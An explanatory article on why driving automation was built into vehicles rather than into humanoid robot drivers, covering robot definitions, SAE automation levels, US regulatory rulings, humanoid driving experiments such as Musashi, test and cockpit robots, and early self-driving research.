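# The self-driving car as a robot: why driving was automated in the vehicle and not by a humanoid driver, and what this means for robot design

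## What counts as a robot, and who counts as the driver

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can travel without a person steering, braking or watching the road, at least in some places and conditions. Cameras and other sensors on its body send data to a computer, which controls the steering, brakes and motor. The best-known examples are robotaxis, ride-hailing cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in several cities, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla are trying to catch up, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

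A human-shaped robot could also drive an unmodified car, because the wheel, pedals, mirrors and windscreen all suit a human body. Researchers in Tokyo have tried this with the humanoid Musashi, but nearly every driving programme put the automation into the car instead. Whether that choice carries over to robots for other jobs depends partly on what people mean by "robot" and "driver", and engineers and lawyers have had to define both words.

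### What makes a machine a robot

Engineers often describe a robot as a loop in which the machine senses its surroundings, a program decides what to do, and motors act on the decision, which changes what the sensors pick up next. This description is useful, but it fits many things. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value and switches on the boiler, yet hardly anyone would call it a robot.

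The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a narrower definition. Its standard vocabulary for the field, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. "Actuated" means that powered parts move it, and "autonomy" is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics* (2025), which ISO's members are now reviewing, keeps this definition word for word. The definition doesn't require any particular shape. The draft defines a humanoid as a robot with body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human, and lists it separately from wheeled and tracked robots.

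A radio-controlled toy car moves under its own power, but it has no autonomy because a person with a transmitter makes every decision, so it is not a robot. ISO has a separate term, "robotic device", for machines that fall just short of being robots, and one of its examples is a remotely operated manipulator.

A dishwasher fails for a different reason. It runs its pumps and heater according to a program, without anyone present, and many models measure how dirty the water is and lengthen the wash when needed. This gives it much more autonomy than the toy car. But a dishwasher does not travel, and it does not handle or position the plates, which stay still during the wash.

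Simple cruise control holds a car at a set speed. The mechanism arguably meets every part of the definition for that one job, since it measures the speed and corrects it without help. The car as a whole does not, because a person still has to steer it.

A Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while a person supervises, is a harder case, and ISO's wording does not settle whether it is a robot. ISO requires only "a degree" of autonomy and suggests judging this by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. A Level 2 car has some of both, but it cannot drive in traffic without human intervention, because somebody has to watch for what it misses. It is probably fairest to call it a robot to a limited degree, and only under supervision.

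A driverless taxi passes on every count. It senses, it computes a response, it moves, and nobody on board has to intervene.

ISO's robotics vocabulary covers at least some road vehicles. ISO lists "person transportation" among the tasks of professional service robots, and the draft defines a mobile robot as one "able to travel under its own control", which describes a robotaxi well. But ISO's robotics committee does not write the standards for every vehicle that fits these definitions. It leaves guided industrial trucks to another committee, and ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems sets the terms for automated road vehicles with SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle industries.

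SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists "robotic" as a term to avoid, because any automation technology could be called robotic and the word conveys nothing about a particular car. SAE also advises against "automated vehicle", because the system automates driving, and a person can still drive many of the cars that have one. This is a fair objection about precision, and it does not contradict ISO. A driverless taxi is a robot in ISO's sense and, in SAE's terms, a vehicle operated by an automated driving system.

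### Two meanings of "driver"

In everyday speech the driver is the person sitting behind the wheel. The word also refers to the job of steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road. For a century the person behind the wheel did this job, so there was little reason to separate the two meanings.

SAE International defines the job without mentioning the seat. Its term is the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a vehicle's operator must do in real time in traffic, and it has these parts:

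- steering
- accelerating and slowing down
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures

Choosing the destination and the route is not part of the driving task, so a passenger who tells a taxi where to go is not driving it.

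The parts of the driving task take different amounts of time. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, follows a scheme J. A. Michon proposed in 1985. Keeping within a lane or braking for a sudden hazard takes milliseconds, while choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic or overtaking takes seconds.

SAE's list does not mention hands or feet. A computer that sends commands directly to the brakes does the same job as a foot on a pedal. Gesturing is the only item on which a human body has an obvious advantage, since a motorist can wave a pedestrian across.

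### The SAE levels

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving task and who takes over when something goes wrong (the "fallback").

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
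| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does the whole driving task, within limits | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does the whole task and the fallback, within limits | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typical human driver could | Rides as a passenger |

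Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance systems. At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software together make up an automated driving system (ADS). Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's level, because it acts only briefly and does not change the person's role.

Level 2 is the easiest level to misread. On a motorway, a Level 2 feature can hold the car in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead for miles, so it may look as if the car is driving. But the system recognises only some of the things that can happen on a road. If it doesn't detect debris in the lane, the person has to see it and brake. SAE defines the levels by the roles the design gives the person and the system, whatever they actually do, so a person who stops paying attention is still the driver.

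At Level 4 nobody in the car has to supervise or respond to anything. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in its fallback. When a Level 3 system encounters something it cannot handle, it alerts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a stable stop, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", without help. In SAE's example, after a failure in a city centre, a vehicle switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, even when the car is empty.

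The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively determine the level. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is therefore still Level 4, and the level does not indicate how well the system drives. One car can also operate at several levels on the same trip, for instance Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park, because the level belongs to the feature in use.

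Every feature at Levels 1 to 4 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is meant to work. All the conditions must hold at once, so a system for dry city streets in daylight is outside its domain when it rains. SAE International regards a description of a feature at these levels as incomplete without its domain. Driverless airport shuttles have been Level 4 for decades, but their domain is a fixed course with physical barriers that keep out unexpected obstacles. A Level 3 feature that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and rain is harder to build, despite its lower level. The limits of a domain do not always match what the technology can do, because a company may set them by where it expects revenue or is willing to accept risk.

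### The 2016 letter to Google

In the United States, the question of who counts as the driver first became pressing with a car that had no steering wheel. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, which tests cars after certification. Many of these standards require a device to be where "the driver" can see or reach it, and federal rules defined a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control ...".

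Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals because it feared that passengers would try to override the computer and make the trip more dangerous. In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the company's self-driving project, asked NHTSA how its safety standards applied to such a car. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this design, treat the self-driving system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat there.

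NHTSA (2016) replied that if no occupant can drive the vehicle, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in this case is the self-driving system. Controls that a driver must be able to reach therefore need only be operable by the computer, which is also the "operator" of the turn signals. NHTSA also confirmed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

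Other requirements still applied as written, including the brake standard, which calls for a foot control. NHTSA observed that the system would have neither feet nor hands, and concluded that a car without a pedal would break the rule, however well it stopped. Only a new rule or an exemption could change that. The agency also limited its answers to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to revoke them. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reports a statement by Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, who called the interpretation significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards. The letter dealt with equipment rules, and did not license the software to drive or settle who pays after a crash.

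NHTSA later withdrew one part of its 2016 letter, which had implied that a company could not certify a car that the agency had no means of testing. For example, the official test of electronic stability control uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so it cannot be run on a car without one. NHTSA (2020) decided that it had misread the law, and that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify such a car anyway. NHTSA also stated in the notice that a manufacturer, by certifying a vehicle, takes responsibility for its compliance with every applicable standard. A company is therefore responsible for a driverless car's compliance even when the driver, for the purposes of those standards, is a piece of equipment.

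Whether a car with no human driver needs a brake pedal is still unsettled after ten years. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance (*Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). Zoox applied for permission, and in July 2026 NHTSA cleared it to charge for rides in up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years, subject to state and local approval. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without seeking an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that decision in September. As of 3 December 2026, the investigation had no public outcome and the final rules had not been issued, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*, 2026).

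A humanoid in the driver's seat would raise almost none of these difficulties for the car. The car would keep its wheel and pedals, and NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) restates the agency's position that any vehicle with manual controls must still meet all the existing requirements, which an ordinary car already does. The same is true of a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car with its controls left in place. The 2016 letter had no reason to address whether a robot could count as an "occupant" seated behind the wheel.

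### The two designs

SAE's definition of an automated driving system covers hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task. It does not specify where the hardware must be, so either of the following designs could in principle reach Level 4.

A **humanoid driver** is a human-shaped robot that sits in the driver's seat and works the wheel and pedals with its arms and legs. Its own cameras view the road through the windscreen, and its own computer chooses a response. The car need not contain any automation, and the robot can in principle get out and do something else.

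In the **vehicle-as-robot** design, the sensors, computer and actuators are part of the car. The sensors are mounted wherever on the body they have the best view, and the computer sends commands to the steering and brakes without using a steering wheel or pedals. The driver's seat can be empty or left out.

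## Robots built to sit in the driver's seat

Only a few laboratories have tried to build a humanoid driver, and their robots mostly drove very slowly or by remote control. Simpler seat robots, which turn the wheel and push the pedals but look nothing like a person, have been far more successful, and test tracks use them routinely. Aircraft engineers have tried both humanoid and simpler robots.

### The case for a humanoid driver

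The best-known argument for giving robots a human form comes from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954). When the detective Elijah Baley asks a roboticist, Dr Gerrigel, why anyone would do this, Gerrigel replies that the human body is nature's most successful general-purpose design, and that people have built all their technology around it. A car's controls suit hands and feet of a certain size, on limbs of a certain length. Chairs, tables, knives and forks fit human measurements too. Gerrigel thinks it is easier to make human-shaped robots than to redesign all the tools.

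Gerrigel also argues that a humanoid robot would be cheaper. A farmer could buy a tractor, a reaper and a car that each contain a robot brain, or could keep ordinary machines and buy one robot to run them all, for perhaps a fiftieth or a hundredth of the price. The saving comes from sharing one expensive brain among many machines. People who favour building the robot into the vehicle point out that the humanoid may no longer be cheaper if brains become cheap while arms and legs stay expensive.

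Researchers at the University of Tokyo, working with a colleague from Toyota, have made a modern version of the argument. Koga, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Body Image Acquisition and Posture Generation with Redundancy*, write that a humanoid can drive a car without special modification and can also do other jobs, such as carrying objects. Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Autonomous Driving by Musculoskeletal Humanoids*, add helping old people, housework and disaster response to the list, and suggest that a robot with a human-like body could serve as a more realistic crash test dummy.

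The world has well over a billion motor vehicles, and very few of them can drive themselves. A robot that could drive any of them would be useful without anybody replacing a car. It could drive someone to the station, carry the suitcases to the platform and drive home.

How strongly an experiment supports the case for a robot driver depends on how much the researchers changed the vehicle and how much of the driving the robot did without a person's help. A robot driver is supposed to work in an unmodified vehicle. If the robot only moves the wheel on command, a person is still driving by remote control.

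### Industrial vehicles and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Some of the first humanoid drivers operated industrial vehicles. Around 2002, engineers at Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) used HRP robots, developed in a government-funded humanoid programme, to drive a lift truck and later a backhoe digger. The robot could sit in the seat and work the levers, but a person controlled it remotely, so that person was the driver in SAE International's terms.

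The largest trial of humanoid driving came in June 2015, at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when radiation kept people out of buildings full of doors, valves and stairs made for people. It wanted robots that could work in such places with ordinary tools and vehicles. In DARPA's earlier Grand Challenges, teams had automated the vehicle itself and raced it. About two dozen teams entered the 2015 finals, and each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks. The first two were driving a small utility vehicle to the site and getting out of it. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, completed all eight in under 45 minutes.

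The car task was awkward mainly because of limited access to the car. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how the University of Bonn's team approached it with Momaro, a robot with two arms and four legs ending in wheels. The team first had access to the vehicle, a Polaris Ranger XP 900, at the competition venue, where it had a few days to work out how to fit the robot inside. The operator, who drove by remote control, had only a few practice runs, all with the engine off, and so could not learn how the car behaved under power.

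Momaro's team placed it sideways on the passenger seat and fitted two parallel wooden bars to the steering wheel, so that the robot could turn the wheel by putting its open gripper between them, without grasping anything. To get out, Momaro rolled slowly backwards and stepped down as soon as it could. It did this successfully on the trial day and again in the first competition run. Many other teams sat their robots dangerously close to the edge of the car so that the robots could leave in a single step, and MIT's robot fell while getting out.

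The vehicle and the robots do not fully support the claim that a human-shaped robot can drive an unmodified car. Momaro's lower half does not resemble a person's, and it drove from outside the driver's seat using two pieces of wood. The University of Tokyo's humanoid, JAXON, had human-like legs but needed a special frame to sit on the seat, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues recall that robots in the challenge turned the wheel with one arm. The wood and the frame were cheap and quick to remove, and a driver with a disability might well fit a similar aid to a steering wheel. But they were still changes to the vehicle, and the task was only a short, slow drive with a person controlling the robot remotely.

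Paolillo, Cherubini and colleagues (2014) worked separately on getting a robot to choose its own steering. In *Toward autonomous car driving by a humanoid robot*, they began with the humanoid HRP-4 and a driving video game. A program set the angle of the wheel from the position of road features in the camera image. A second program let the robot's hands yield slightly to the forces on them, so that it could turn the wheel without straining its arms or breaking anything.

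The next version used a real car. In *Autonomous car driving by a humanoid robot* (2017), Paolillo, Gergondet and colleagues put HRP-2Kai, a modified AIST robot, at the controls. Its supervisor could drive by remote control, let the robot help, or hand over completely. In the last mode the robot used its camera to steer for the centre of the road. It had no access to the speedometer signal, so it estimated the speed from accelerometer readings and the movement of the road surface in the camera image, and pressed the gas pedal to reach the chosen speed. This is much closer to the humanoid driver of the argument, since the robot did all the sensing. However, the method did not deal with other traffic, and Paolillo and colleagues describe it as the central part of a longer task that also includes walking to the car, getting in, starting it and getting out.

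### Musashi

The most complete attempt so far is the University of Tokyo's Musashi robot. Kawaharazuka and colleagues concluded from the Robotics Challenge that ordinary humanoids were too stiff and had the wrong proportions for a car seat, so they copied the human body much more closely. Instead of the usual motor at each joint, Musashi has 74 artificial muscles that move 39 joints, not counting its hands. A motor in each muscle winds a strong synthetic cord, and muscles pull against each other across a joint as they do in a human arm or leg. Pieces of rubber at the ends of the cords make the body springy, and the robot can stiffen itself by pulling opposing muscles tighter.

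The rest of the body follows the same plan. Musashi's eyes are cameras that swivel, and the team left out lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar because people don't have them. Nine sensors in each hand measure contact force. The feet detect force over their whole surface, including the top, so the robot can feel when a foot has slipped under the brake pedal and put the foot back. In separate tests, Musashi pulled a handbrake, turned a key, worked the indicator lever and spotted a person in the side mirror.

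A body like this is hard to control, because the cords stretch and rub in ways that nobody can calculate exactly. To deal with this, Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Task-specific Self-body Controller Acquisition by Musculoskeletal Humanoids*, first presented in 2019, had the robot push the accelerator at random for 60 seconds while a computer recorded the ankle angle and the car's speed five times a second. They trained a small neural network on the resulting 300 data points to predict the car's speed over the next 30 steps, or six seconds, from the present state and a planned sequence of ankle angles.

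The controller then works backwards. It starts with a plan for the ankle, predicts the speeds that would result, and scores the plan with this formula:

L = (mean squared error between predicted and target speeds) + α × (mean squared change between one ankle angle and the next)

The first term penalises the wrong speed, and the second penalises jerky pedalling. α, set to 30, controls how much smoothness matters. The controller calculates how L would change if each planned angle were slightly different, adjusts the angles to lower L, and repeats. It begins with eleven versions of the plan, improves them all in ten rounds of large steps, and refines the best in twenty rounds of smaller steps. Then it sends the first angle to the robot and starts again a fifth of a second later.

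The team compared this with two versions of a PID controller, the standard method in industry, which makes corrections based on the error, its running total and its rate of change. The first version controlled speed directly, and the second aimed for a suitable acceleration. The car had to reach 5 or 10 km/h and settle there.

| Controller | Time to settle within 20% of 5 km/h | Time to settle within 10% of 10 km/h |
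|---|---|---|
| PID on speed | 22.9 s | 27.5 s |
| PID on acceleration | 10.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Learned controller | 0.9 s | 5.3 s |

The learned controller was much faster, although the researchers accept that better tuning might have helped the other controllers. The test conditions were also very gentle. The vehicle, a tiny electric delivery car called a COMS, stood indoors with its front wheels blocked and its rear wheels on rollers. For safety, the team limited the motor's torque to 5 newton-metres and had an emergency stop button. The program read the speed from the car's own software, so the robot did not judge it by eye.

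Outdoors, on the university's Kashiwa campus, the results were worse. In the first test Musashi pressed the accelerator, stopped the car when it recognised a person ahead, set off again, and stopped at the sound of a car horn. But it could not hold its target speed. The network had learned how the car behaves on rollers, which have less friction than the road and no slopes, so the car slowed in the first minute and later sped up on a downhill stretch. The robot also could not control how hard it braked, and the researchers expect this to matter more at higher speeds.

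The second test was a right turn at a crossing. Musashi held the brake at a red light and released it when the light changed. The car then crept forward without any accelerator, because the robot could not steer quickly enough for a higher speed. Musashi pushed the wheel round with both hands, moved first the left hand and then the right back to its starting point, and pushed again. It turned the wheel about 180 degrees in 70 seconds, and the whole turn took about two minutes. A person told the robot when to start turning the wheel back.

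At 5 km/h, the speed of the pedal tests, a car would travel about 97 metres in the 70 seconds Musashi's arms took to turn the wheel half a turn. Musashi's car was only creeping, so it did not go that far during the turn. At 50 km/h, a normal speed in town, the distance would be nearly a kilometre.

Musashi's hands caused some of the trouble. The robot pressed its palms against the wheel instead of gripping it, because its fingers sometimes caught on the rim and it could not free them. When the team tried the crossed-arm steering that many people use, the arms got in each other's way and the hands snagged. These are ordinary engineering problems that faster, smoother hands may solve, but they come from copying the human body. A motor on the steering column would avoid them because it has no arms or fingers.

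Musashi's perception was also limited. It used YOLOv3, a general object detector that the researchers had not trained further for driving. The robot did not estimate distance, so it braked when a person looked large enough and was near the centre of the camera image. It did not detect road markings, and it drove only in daylight. At night, the detector could not pick out pedestrians and traffic lights that people could still see in the camera images.

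The car had its ordinary steering wheel and pedals, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe Musashi as the first robot to drive with both arms without a special seat frame. But the boot held batteries, power supplies, a Wi-Fi router and a computer for recognising objects, another computer ran outside the car, and the speed reading came from the car's electronics. Much of this equipment was needed because Musashi is a laboratory prototype, and the team thinks the car could one day supply the robot's power. The dependence on the car's speed signal matters more, because a robot that needs data from each car's software will not work in just any car.

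Musashi did not get into the car during these experiments, although TechRadar's *Forget self-driving cars, the robot can get in and drive for you* describes the project as a robot that can climb into any car. The team lists climbing in as future work, along with finding the car's position, planning a route through traffic and combining the separate skills into one system. To drive a different car, Musashi would have to learn new pedals and a new wheel, and find the key and handbrake again. The researchers say they do not yet have a good measure of the robot's performance or safety, and have not reached long endurance tests.

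Musashi's predecessor Kengoro had even more trouble with the steering wheel. At first its hand came off the wheel almost as soon as the test began, because its body had not moved to where the program expected. Koga and colleagues then replaced the steering wheel with a visual marker and had the robot practise many arm positions around it while the head camera compared each hand's position with the marker. After this training, Kengoro turned the wheel steadily by 10 degrees in each direction. Kengoro, too, was supposed to need no changes to the car, but Koga and colleagues had to remove the wheel to train it.

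### Go-karts in 2025 and 2026

Commercial humanoids have become much easier to buy since the Tokyo experiments, so people outside research laboratories can now try putting one in the driver's seat. The Munich software company TNG Technology Consulting bought a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, named it G1PO, and taught it to drive a go-kart. The robot has 43 joint motors and uses lidar to find its way around the office, according to TNG's *Unitree G1 Roboter "G1PO"* (2025). TNG's *Big Techday 25* (2025), which advertises a talk on the experiments, gives the kart's speed as 30 km/h, well above any speed Musashi attempted.

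People did at least part of the driving for the humanoid robot G1PO. Klingmann and Weyer's conference talk *Selbstfahrende humanoide Roboter fährt Go-Kart* (2025) first covered keeping the robot firmly in its seat, then turning the wheel, then driving with an Xbox game controller. It went on to the depth camera, lidar and image analysis that would let the robot steer for itself, though even that part kept "humans in the loop". According to TNG Technology Consulting's *Humanoid robot takes the wheel* (2025), people still helped G1PO steer at a show race against a GT3 sports car in Munich.

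TNG Technology Consulting's *Humanoid robot drives a go-kart* (2026) announced a drive through the Deutsches Museum in Munich for 17 August 2026. TNG presents the kart project as a demonstration and a learning platform, not as a way to automate road traffic. A go-kart is far easier to drive than a car because it has an open seat and a small wheel that needs little turning, and the track has no pedestrians or junctions. Still, a small company got a mass-produced humanoid to work a vehicle's controls at 30 km/h, while a university laboratory needed years of building muscles and joints to come close to this at walking pace. Car engineers are also interested in humanoid drivers. *Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2026), a press release from ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University, asks in its title whether humanoid robots will take over driving.

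### Seat robots without a human shape

Test engineers put machines in the driver's position because comparing the brakes or handling of two cars requires repeating exactly the same manoeuvre in each, which people cannot do well enough. A steering robot has a motor that attaches to the steering wheel or replaces it, while separate actuators push the pedals. Satellite positioning and motion sensors measure where the car is, and the robot corrects the steering to hold a planned path, often to within a few centimetres. Some cars on test tracks run this way with nobody inside.

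These machines can turn a wheel very quickly. The American test of electronic stability control, which requires a machine to turn the steering wheel, starts with a slow turn at 13.5 degrees a second. Musashi averaged about 2.6. The main part of the test swings the wheel from side to side at 0.7 cycles a second, up to an angle of 270 degrees or more. For a 270-degree swing, the wheel's speed peaks at 2π × 0.7 × 270, or nearly 1,200 degrees a second, which is more than 400 times Musashi's average. A strong motor can reach this speed because it is bolted to the wheel, so it has no arms to move and cannot lose its grip.

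Emissions laboratories use a similar machine, without the steering, to drive cars on rolling roads. The test sets a speed for every second, and the robot works the pedals to follow those speeds more consistently than a person would.

Neither machine watches for traffic, because the track or laboratory is clear and the path or speed is fixed in advance. A project in Braunschweig in the late 1990s added sensors to detect the track and obstacles. Volkswagen needed people to drive cars for long periods over rough durability tracks, which wears out both the drivers and the cars. With partners that included the city's technical university, the company developed a robot for the front seat that worked the wheel, pedals and gear lever, and mounted the sensors on the car. This design made sense because the test cars changed constantly while the route stayed the same.

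Motorcycles are a special case because they have little room for hidden machinery and a rider has to keep them upright at low speed. In 2015 the Japanese manufacturer Yamaha showed Motobot, a robot that rides an ordinary racing motorcycle. It has a roughly human outline because it has to sit on the saddle and reach the handlebars, but its actuators only steer and work the throttle, brakes, clutch and gears. On a California track in 2017, Valentino Rossi, a multiple world champion, lapped in about 85.7 seconds. Motobot took about 117.5 seconds, 37% longer, and it followed a course that engineers had measured for it. Yamaha built the robot to study what good riders do and never planned to sell it as a chauffeur.

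### Robots in the cockpit

Removable robots make more sense in aircraft than in cars, because many aircraft stay in service for decades and changing their flight controls requires expensive engineering and new safety approval. DARPA's ALIAS (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System) programme began in the mid-2010s to develop a kit that could go into existing aircraft and do much of a co-pilot's work.

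Aurora Flight Sciences, one of the companies in the programme, mounted a robot arm in the co-pilot's position. The arm flew in small aircraft such as the Cessna Caravan, and in 2017 it landed a simulated Boeing 737. The helicopter maker Sikorsky instead connected its automation to the aircraft's own flight controls. In February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with this system flew for about half an hour over Kentucky with nobody on board. The programme began with removable kits, but its best-known result came from a system built into the aircraft.

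ROBOpilot kept to the original idea. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company DZYNE Technologies designed it to replace the pilot's seat in a light aircraft. Its actuators hold the control yoke, press the rudder pedals and work the throttle and switches, while cameras read the dials on the instrument panel. Because it uses the pilot's controls, the aircraft's wiring does not have to be changed, just as Musashi was meant to drive a car without modifications. In August 2019 ROBOpilot flew a 1968 Cessna in Utah for 2.2 hours, from take-off to landing, with no one on board. A landing accident later that month damaged the aircraft, and ROBOpilot flew again in September 2020.

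The nearest equivalent to a humanoid driver is Pibot, a humanoid pilot built by a KAIST team led by David Hyunchul Shim. It is about 1.6 metres tall, weighs 65 kilograms, and uses its arms and fingers to work the ordinary cockpit controls. A language model lets it read flight manuals and emergency procedures, so engineers would not have to program it by hand for each aircraft. When KAIST presented it in 2023, it had flown only in a simulator.

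Flying suits these robots better than driving does. An aircraft in the air meets few obstacles, and instruments and air traffic control provide much of the information a pilot needs. Larger aircraft also have two sets of controls, so Aurora's arm could sit on one side while a human pilot watched from the other and took over if it made a mistake. An ordinary car has only one set, and a humanoid driver would take the seat a person would need to correct it, so the Tokyo team had to rely on weak motors and a stop button.

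### Where a removable robot is the sensible choice

Asimov's cost argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose an owner has N vehicles and needs M of them to drive themselves at the same time. Building automation into every vehicle costs c each, while a removable robot costs r and the owner needs only M of them. Leaving aside running costs, the robots are cheaper when M × r < N × c, or equivalently when r/c < N/M.

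A test centre that handles 50 different cars a year, two at a time, needs only two robots, so removable robots save money if each costs less than 25 times as much as converting a car. They also let the centre test the cars as customers will drive them. A taxi company that sends out its whole fleet every morning needs a robot for every car, so each robot would have to cost less than sensors and motors built into the car. That is hard to imagine at present for a full humanoid, which needs dozens of joints to reach the wheel.

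Other good uses also involve automating many vehicles, each for a short time. An air force may want to fly an old aircraft without a crew for a few dangerous missions and then return it to its pilots. Rescuers might have to move whatever lorry or digger is at a disaster site, which was the situation DARPA had in mind. Converting the vehicle would take too long for jobs like these, and even a slow robot would be useful.

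A private household with one car also has an N/M of 1, but this would matter less if the family already owned a humanoid for cooking and lifting, because its body would be paid for and driving would add only the cost of software. This is the strongest form of the Tokyo team's argument about baggage and housework. It depends on a humanoid that people trust both in the kitchen and at 100 km/h, with hands quick enough to swerve, and no experiment has tested one at anything near that speed.

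## How self-driving programmes came to automate the car itself

Self-driving cars are older than nearly all the robots that engineers have put in the driver's seat. When laboratories first tried to automate driving, they argued about whether to put the equipment in the car or in the road, and hardly discussed putting a robot at the wheel.

### The road or the car

In the 1920s and 1930s, inventors demonstrated "phantom cars", which a person in another car drove by radio, according to Red Hat's podcast episode *Robot as Vehicle*. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors promised that cars would drive themselves along new motorways by 1960. In the experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, cars followed the magnetic field from magnets or electric cables under the road surface, much as a train follows its track.

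In his 1970s essay *Computer Controlled Cars*, John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued against guiding cars by cable. A car that follows a cable cannot detect a dog, a child, a pothole or a box that has fallen off a lorry, so the road would have to be closed to everything else. Such a car is also useless until somebody has rebuilt the road. McCarthy wanted an "automatic chauffeur", a computer in the car with a television camera that had the same view as a human driver. It would work on existing roads, and the first person to buy one would benefit even if nobody else did.

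A study in McCarthy's laboratory from 1967 to 1971 began with three rules: nobody would modify the roads, each car would perceive everything it needed by itself, and it could travel with nobody on board. A humanoid driver would not require changes to the roads either, so McCarthy's objection to cables does not apply to it. But he did not discuss one, and his laboratory assumed that the car itself should be automated.

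Stanford's experimental vehicle carried only the camera. A computer in the laboratory, linked to it by radio, steered it along a white line. McCarthy estimated that a computer good enough to drive would fill a large van and cost $400,000 to $800,000 at 1970s prices. Proving that the system was five times safer than a person would take about 25,000 car-years of driving.

Japan's state mechanical engineering laboratory began experiments in 1961 with guidance cables in the road. In the 1970s it moved the guidance into the car by building the Intelligent Vehicle, often called the Tsukuba vehicle. On-board circuits compared images from two television cameras, mounted one above the other at the front, to locate guard rails beside the track. The car followed the rails at about 10 km/h. Ernst Dickmanns, who led the German work that came next, credits the project's engineer, Sadayuki Tsugawa, with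 the first attempt to guide a road vehicle by camera with the processing on board (Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*).

The laboratory later added dead reckoning, which estimates a vehicle's position from its own movements. According to ITS Asia-Pacific's *1970 Intelligent Vehicle (Japan)*, this let the car drive from a starting point to a goal and avoid an obstacle on the way. *Autonomous Navigation of the Vehicle with Vision System* (Yatabe, Hirose and Tsugawa, 1991) describes the car as fully autonomous, needing no one at the wheel. The road needed no cable, but the early version depended on the rails, which most roads don't have.

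### Dickmanns's vans

Dickmanns was an aerospace engineer who moved to the university of the German armed forces in Munich in 1975. He expected microprocessors to become about ten times faster every four or five years, so he chose a problem that the computers of the day could not solve. His group first used a camera to balance a rod on a moving cart, and then turned to motorways, which have no pedestrians, junctions or traffic lights and whose curves follow known rules.

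Other laboratories took seconds or even minutes to analyse one video image. Dickmanns insisted on at least ten images a second, so that a vehicle at 36 km/h would move only a metre between them. To manage this, his program did not analyse whole images. It kept a simple description of the road ahead, in which the curvature C at distance l is

C = C₀ + C₁ × l

where C₀ is the curvature at the vehicle and C₁ is how fast the bend tightens or opens out. From this and the vehicle's motion, the program predicted where the lane edges would appear in the next image, and it searched only small windows around those places. It then corrected its description:

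new estimate = prediction + K × (measured edge position − predicted edge position)

K determines how much weight the program gives the camera relative to its own prediction. An early version examined up to six windows of 32 by 32 pixels, together about a tenth of a small video image, and did not have to store old images.

In 1984 the Munich group bought a five-tonne Mercedes van and named it VaMoRs. It had to be large to carry racks of electronics and a 220-volt generator. The cameras sat on the dashboard on a platform that could turn towards points of interest, somewhat like a pair of eyes. The steering motor was in the bay of the left front wheel, not at the steering wheel, according to *Van VaMoRs*, a page on the group's website. In 1987 the Bavarian motorway authority lent the group more than 20 km of finished Autobahn that had not yet opened. VaMoRs reached 96 km/h there, the top speed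 its engine allowed.

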